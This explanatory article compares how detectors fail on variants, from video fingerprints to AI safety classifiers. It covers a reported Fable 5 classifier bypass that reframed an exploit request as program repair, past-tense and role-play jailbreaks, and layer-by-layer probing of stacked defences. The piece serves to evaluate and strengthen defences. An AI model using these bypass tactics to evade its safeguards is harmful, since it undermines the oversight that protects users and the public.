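While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* report the 99% figure, but neither has an independent measurement.

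The 99% answers only one of the three questions that RapidResponseBench asks about a repair:

| Question | RapidResponseBench, retrained guard | Fable 5, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it stop the observed attack? | More than 240 times fewer successes | Blocks more than 99% of cases |
| How well does it stop variants? | More than 15 times fewer successes | No published figure |
| How many more harmless requests does it block? | A slight increase on WildChat | More in coding and debugging, with no published figure |

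Anthropic's post doesn't explain what counts as a case, how many there were or who wrote them. Blocking 99% of them would be easy if they were repeated attempts with almost the same wording, and more impressive if they included many different programs and phrasings, but either way the figure describes only one technique. The equivalent in the library would be blocking nearly every request to correct a plot summary, when a reader could still ask for a quiz about the ending, with an answer key.

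Even if the new classifier detects 99% of attempts with Amazon's technique, it may detect far fewer attempts with variants. If it missed variants 16 times as often, as RapidResponseBench's guard did in the earlier illustration, it would let 16% of them through. This isn't an estimate for Fable 5, which uses a different classifier, faces a different kind of attack and has other safeguards behind the classifier.

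This repair is also likely to be harder than those in the benchmark. Most of the benchmark's attacks look odd, with codes, nested tasks or long runs of examples, and few ordinary users write anything similar. A request to repair a program, however, is among the most common that programmers make of a model. If a developer generated 1,000 imitations of it and labelled them all as attacks, the detector would learn from examples that look like everyday work. To measure how often the retrained detector wrongly flags such work, the developer would need a large collection of real debugging requests, because few ordinary chat prompts resemble the attack.

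Moussouris predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figures contradict the first prediction if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, while the increase in blocked coding requests supports the second. The title of her 2 July post, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders", shows that the repair had not changed her mind.

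When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone repeating Amazon's experiment might therefore still get similar results from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards stop them. That fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only what other available models can't do. Given that aim, a better test than counting blocked requests would be to take flaws that only Fable 5 can find and count how many of them users could still find by varying the request.

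Later studies don't fill this gap. The rewordings in the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made harmful requests more persuasive, whereas the Amazon researchers had asked for ordinary programming work.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute in June arose because the company and the government had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

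- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn or find the technique

The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the calculation understates the danger, for example because no fix will be available soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

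In examples that Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack that many tutorials explain gets CJS-0. In another example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, would be serious if it did so before anyone else could find the flaw. A jailbreak that reveals it today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

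Anthropic and the officials disagreed about what the Fable 5 bypass could do, and assessors would have had to settle that by testing before they could score it on the scale. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the rating CJS-0, however simple the method. The officials said the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would mean high scores for both capability gain and breadth. None of the scale's four scores measures whether a repair also stops variants.

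Who scores a reported bypass also matters. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Rapid retraining depends on such reports and on the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It has also opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

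Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It makes no such promise for bypasses at the bottom of the severity scale. Amazon's bypass would belong at the bottom if Anthropic's assessment is right, yet it led to a new classifier within 18 days. A government order kept the model offline for most of that time.

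## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In 2019 people got copies of the Christchurch video past Facebook by filming a television screen. In 2026 Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers by asking for repairs to a program instead of a security review. In both cases the input was unlike the detector's known examples, but the causes and the fixes that might help differ. The table compares all eight cases. Its second column uses the spoiler forum example's scale of distance, which runs from an exact copy to a new tactic with the same aim.

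| Case | Distance of the missed variants | Who produced them | What the detector relied on | Test that revealed the gap | What narrowed it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch video | Edited copies | Users who re-cut, filmed or re-uploaded it, some of them to evade detection | Fingerprints of known versions | A count of copies that got online; later tests on edited images and films | Audio matching and over 800 new fingerprints; someone had to find each version first |
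| Malware | From edited copies to new families | Malware developers | Static features of the file | Training on older files, testing on newer ones | Monthly labels: a score of 0.71 instead of 0.58 for 709 examined apps, 0.82 for all 71,988 |
| Deepfakes | New tool, similar result | Developers of generators, mostly in pursuit of better output | Traces of older tools | Fakes from the internet; generators left out of training | Training on thousands of generators: 89% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, still too low for judging real cases |
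| Hate speech | Edited copies and rewordings, plus harmless look-alikes | Researchers, guided by people who work on online hate | Single words and names of groups | Functional tests with minimal pairs | Newer language models, at 95% to 97%, perhaps with some help from leakage |
| Prompt attacks | Same tactic in another dataset's form | Compilers of other datasets | Format and phrasing of a dataset | Leaving one dataset out | Almost nothing: seven repairs changed the result by −1.75 to +0.7 points |
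| Refusal training | Same content reworded | Researchers with a language model | Probably tense and alarm words | Past-tense requests, 20 attempts each | Extra refusals in training: attack success fell from 74% to 0%, over-refusal rose from 3% to 22% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | New tactics, same aim | Red teamers working for prizes | Examples written from rules; separate verdicts on prompt and answer | Bug bounties and a public challenge | Judging prompt and answer together: half as many jailbreaks per attempt, 50% more computing until a cheap first stage cut the cost |
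| Fable 5 bypass | New tactic, same aim, if harmful at all | Amazon's researchers | Not public | The researchers' report | A new classifier: over 99% of the reported technique blocked, more false alarms in coding |

The rates in the last column come from different tests, so they don't show which detector was best. The distances are easier to compare, and the cases confirm that distance is a poor predictor of how hard a variant is to detect. Spaces between letters hardly slow a reader, yet they roughly halved the share of hateful statements that two detectors caught. Role-play and encodings change a request much more, but the Constitutional Classifiers still blocked nearly all automated attacks of that kind.

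Deepfakes fit the scale badly, because a viewer sees the same sort of fake whichever generator made it.

### Training examples leave the rule open

If many rules fit the training examples equally well, a detector may learn one that has little to do with harm. The deepfake, hate speech and prompt-attack cases support this explanation most directly, because researchers could identify cues such as an old generator's traces, the name of a group or the layout of a dataset. The past-tense study also fits, because a few hundred new examples stopped the attack. This means the model could learn a broader rule, but its earlier training hadn't required it to.

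Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts evidently don't fully explain the gap between Fomin's shuffled test and his test on left-out datasets. Many of his datasets are of this kind, but the gap was still 12.5 points when he looked only at five that mix the two.

The explanation doesn't apply to the copies of the Christchurch video. The designers of the fingerprints wrote the matching rule themselves, so it didn't depend on training examples that could have fit more than one rule.

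#### Hallucination detectors, where nobody attacks

A language model hallucinates when it states something that is false or that its source material doesn't support. Some detectors try to recognise this from the model's internal activations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines several of them on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that people checked for hallucinations.

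RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing a text from structured data. For Llama-2 7B, an openly available model from 2023, the annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts written from data, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. The task alone therefore predicts the label fairly well. The researchers wrote a rule that flags every text written from data and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.71, against 0.73 for one version of ReDeEP, a leading detector. Within each task, that version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts written from data, which is worse than guessing.

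A small example shows how a mixture can produce a good score from useless parts. Suppose 9 of 10 texts written from data contain a hallucination, and 4 of 10 summaries do. A detector gives every text from data a score of 0.8 and every summary 0.3. Within each task it can't tell anything apart, so its AUC there is 0.5. Across both tasks there are 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of a flawed and a sound output. The flawed one scores higher in 54 pairs, lower in 4, and the same in 33. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

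(54 + 33/2) / 91 = 0.77

Dubanowska and colleagues took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Five methods that had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2025.

Nobody had altered these outputs to fool a detector, so this kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. The tested models are old and small, but newer work found a similar failure. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that a detector built on individual neurons did worse than chance when applied to other subject areas, and advises developers to collect labels and retrain for each area.

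There may also be no single rule for a detector to learn, because "hallucination" covers misreading a source, inventing a name and several other faults. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend building detectors for narrower targets, such as whether the model knows a particular person or thing at all.

### Attackers choose the variants

Some cases involve an attacker who searches for the detector's weakest point. When a new image generator leaves different traces, a detector may do well or badly on it by chance. But a malware developer can scan each draft, revise it until no security product flags it, and release only the drafts that pass. A detector's average miss rate matters little to an attacker who can look for the misses and then repeat them.

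The malware, Constitutional Classifiers and Fable 5 cases support this explanation. So does the Christchurch case, in which people worked together to edit the video so that it would evade detection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences that had done well on fixed sets of attacks did far worse against attackers who adapted to them.

It is harder to tell how much attackers contribute to these failures. Facebook never said how many of the 800 variants came from people trying to evade detection. In the longest Android study, harmless apps had changed even more than malware, so much of the decline in detection would probably have happened without any attempt at evasion.

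Broader training data can fix a detector that fails only because its data were too narrow, at least until conditions change. But if an attacker is watching the detector, each repair prompts the attacker to change tactics, so the developer has to keep updating it.

### People disagree about what is harmful

Some apparent misses are disagreements about the label. For example, there is a dispute over whether the Fable 5 bypass was ordinary defensive work. The claims of permission in Cisco Talos's logs raise the same problem.

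Anthropic acknowledges in its account of its cyber classifiers that whether penetration testing and exploit writing are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authority. It prohibits some techniques that defenders use regularly because they help attackers far more than defenders. The label for such a technique therefore reflects a judgment about whom it helps more, which nobody can determine from the request.

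One of its categories changes over time because it depends on what other models can do. If several competing models become able to find a certain kind of flaw, a request to look for that flaw moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even though its wording is the same. The classifier's training labels would then be out of date.

Biology has the same ambiguity. In explaining its broad biology rules, Anthropic points out that scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Someone looking for a poison might ask for help with the same step.

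Disagreement about labels can't be the general cause, however. The annotators of HateCheck agreed on almost every label, yet the detectors still failed. No one disputes that a password-stealing program is harmful, or that a recompressed copy of a murder video shows the murder. Having people label an input without knowing the detector's verdict can show whether disagreement is the problem. If they disagree, more training examples won't settle it, but a clearer policy or a check of who is asking might.

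### False alarms limit how far a detector can reach

A developer could catch almost every near variant by flagging almost everything. Fomin tested two ready-made detectors that come close to opposite extremes, although both companies built theirs on the same language model, DeBERTa. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 8% of the injections in outside material. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

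Few operators could use either ProtectAI's or Deepset's detector. In a stream of 1,000 prompts with 10 such injections, ProtectAI's would typically catch one and raise about 42 false alarms, while Deepset's would catch all 10 but raise about 816 false alarms.

The limit on false alarms applies in all eight cases, from the cut-off for matching fingerprints to the threshold of a chat filter. But it doesn't explain why some harmful inputs score lower than harmless ones. A detector that scored every harmful input above every harmless one could catch every harmful one without any false alarms. When a detector ranks some inputs wrongly, the limit only determines how many harmful ones it misses as a result.

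How much a detector can cover also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. On Facebook, a false alarm could take up reviewers' time during a real attack, whereas people whose biology questions Fable 5 blocked still got an answer from a weaker model. Refusing nearly all such questions outright would have been much harder to justify. Reducing the harm from false alarms can therefore allow a detector to cover more cases, even if the detector itself is no better.

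### A hundred tries at a 1% miss rate

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a detector misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, or one attack in 2,000.

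Real attempts to get past a detector aren't independent, and the dependence between them can raise or lower the chance that one gets through. An ordinary classifier will block the same message again if it is resent. A slightly changed message may still contain whatever got the first one blocked.

The chances also differ between requests, as they did in the past-tense study. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average miss rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, the share of requests that succeed is

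½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

and it can never exceed 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found such differences in records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the formula for independent attempts held well. Averaged over all requests, most models followed a power law instead:

−log(average success rate after *k* attempts) ≈ *a* · *k*^(−*b*)

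where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. To see where this comes from, imagine that the chances per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), or about 1% after 100. If every request had the average chance of 50%, practically none would still fail. The few very hard requests slow the average down. Llama-3 8B, on which every request eventually succeeded, showed no such slowdown.

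With 100 attempts per request, a tester can't distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of success from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how the chances of success are distributed across requests, including those too small to measure directly, and use this to forecast the success rate with many more attempts.

Attackers who learn can do far better than the formula suggests. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) considers an attacker who must get through several defences and keeps each solution once it works. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts independently, an attacker guessing blindly must beat all three at once, which takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer is blocking needs about 10 tries for each, or 30 altogether.

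But every attempt also gives the company a chance to notice. If it notices 5% of attempts, someone who makes 30 has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of never being noticed. If ten people separately make 30 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them is never noticed rises to about 91%.

### Vassilev's proof

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing and repair can ever finish the job. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, offers a mathematical proof. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. The argument runs as follows:

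1. A prompt can have any length, so there are infinitely many possible prompts.
2. Infinitely many of them are forbidden. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, someone could add harmless text to it and get a longer one that is still forbidden.
3. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.
4. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits." Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
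5. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. Only the number *n* in this program varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. For *n* = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 5,000, the total is 5,020, far below a million.
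6. Suppose the program outputs a prompt. That prompt then has a program much shorter than *n* bits, so the statement about it is false. But the checker accepts only true statements. The program can therefore never output anything, and the checker never confirms the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the six steps don't establish this. The checker can't confirm a certain fact about the length of programs, but a filter doesn't need that fact to block a prompt. For example, a library that blocked every message would have a finite rule and would let no spoiler through. Step 5 also assumes a program that can tell which prompts are forbidden, and such a program could serve as a perfect filter.

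Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, so Vassilev adds a version for finitely many prompts. This version has a further gap, because if short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, the statement in step 4 is false for every one of them and the checker hasn't missed a true statement. Still, Vassilev is right that a modern model's input can hold too many different prompts for anyone to test them all.

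*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a limit that applies more directly to detectors. It considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. For the classes of dangerous program the paper covers, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. Such a guardrail could decide whether any given program is dangerous, and the paper relies on a result that no method can do this. A finite blacklist also fails, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. The limit applies to programs, not to questions in ordinary language, and it does not rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program but also some safe ones.

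Vassilev also argues, less formally than in his theorem, that language offers endless ways to say the same thing while any policy has a limited number of rules, and that ambiguity makes it hard to tell which rule applies. The eight cases support this argument better than his theorem does.

### Whether a bypass exists and what it costs to find

Proving that a bypass exists does not establish how long it would take to find. A detector that can be bypassed may still be useful if the bypass is slow to find, just as a combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it.

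If each attempt to evade a detector costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. Suppose an attempt costs $1 in time and computing. A success then costs an average of $100 against a detector that misses 1% of attempts, and $1 million against one that misses one in a million. Both detectors can be bypassed, but only the first is worth attacking for a $10,000 prize.

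Vassilev accepts this distinction. His proof gives attackers no method for building exploits, and in NIST's June 2026 announcement he says the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. He recommends constant red teaming, updates after every discovery, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Anthropic similarly says of Fable 5 that complete robustness is probably impossible and that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks expensive.

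How much effort an attack takes depends on what the attacker wants. Anthropic reports that testers spent thousands of hours in total before Fable 5's release without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute got malicious answers to single questions within hours. The results are compatible because a method for one question can take much less effort to find than a method for a whole subject.

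Attackers can also share the cost of finding a bypass. If 1,000 people split a $1 million cost evenly, each pays $1,000, and someone who reads about the bypass on a public website pays almost nothing. Retraining on a reported bypass helps most when attackers share it, because retraining can reduce the number of people who repeat the bypass, though it can't prevent the first success.

### What each kind of test can establish

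The table ranks the methods by how much a good result says about a detector that has to face attackers, starting with the weakest.

| Method | What a good result supports | What a bad result shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled test on the same sources | The detector has learned its own collections | It hasn't learned even those | Every new source |
| Functional tests and minimal pairs | It handles the listed changes | A specific weakness | Changes nobody listed; how often the weakness matters in use |
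| Held-out-source or time-ordered test | It copes with new data like the data left out | How much accuracy new data can cost | Attackers who respond to the detector |
| New variants of a repaired bypass | The repair covers more than the reported wording | The repair is narrow | Variants the testers didn't think of |
| Adaptive red teaming | These people, with these tools, needed more than this many hours | A bypass exists and costs at most this much | Better attackers; false alarms in ordinary use |

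A working bypass found by red teaming is the strongest evidence in the table, because one is enough to prove that the detector can be bypassed. If red teamers find none, how much that shows depends on how capable they were. Failing a shuffled test is also informative, but almost every detector that took one in the eight cases passed.

A good result on a held-out-source test doesn't guarantee safety in use, as Fomin warns. These tests are quick to run on simple detectors, since retraining a linear probe takes minutes. For a large model that needs fine-tuning, repeating the training for each of 17 datasets may take too much compute, and holding out only two or three very different sources is a reasonable compromise.

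When no one is trying to evade the detector, as with hallucinations, a developer can learn most of what they need to know from a held-out-source test and minimal pairs. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend also comparing the detector with a crude rule based on obvious features of the training data. A detector that barely beats a rule such as "flag every text written from data" has probably learned little more than that rule.

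A detector that faces attackers needs to be tested on data from sources left out of its training, on harmless look-alikes and against adaptive red teaming, all at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer can quote the attack result from a strict setting and the false positive rate from a lenient one. Sharma and colleagues make clear that, for the first Constitutional Classifiers, the prototype that withstood the invited red team was much stricter than the version with the low refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both results for the same system, which is closer to what a buyer or regulator needs.

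Red teamers should report their attempts and hours as well as their successes, since finding no bypass in ten hours is much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,700. After a repair, someone who didn't design it should write the new variants, because a developer who writes both the training examples and the test will tend to think of the same changes for both.

Monitoring the detector in use reveals the actual mix of requests, which none of these tests can do. But if the monitor and the detector learned from similar examples, the monitor can miss the same cases. It therefore needs an independent source of information, such as outside reports or people who read a random sample of unflagged conversations.
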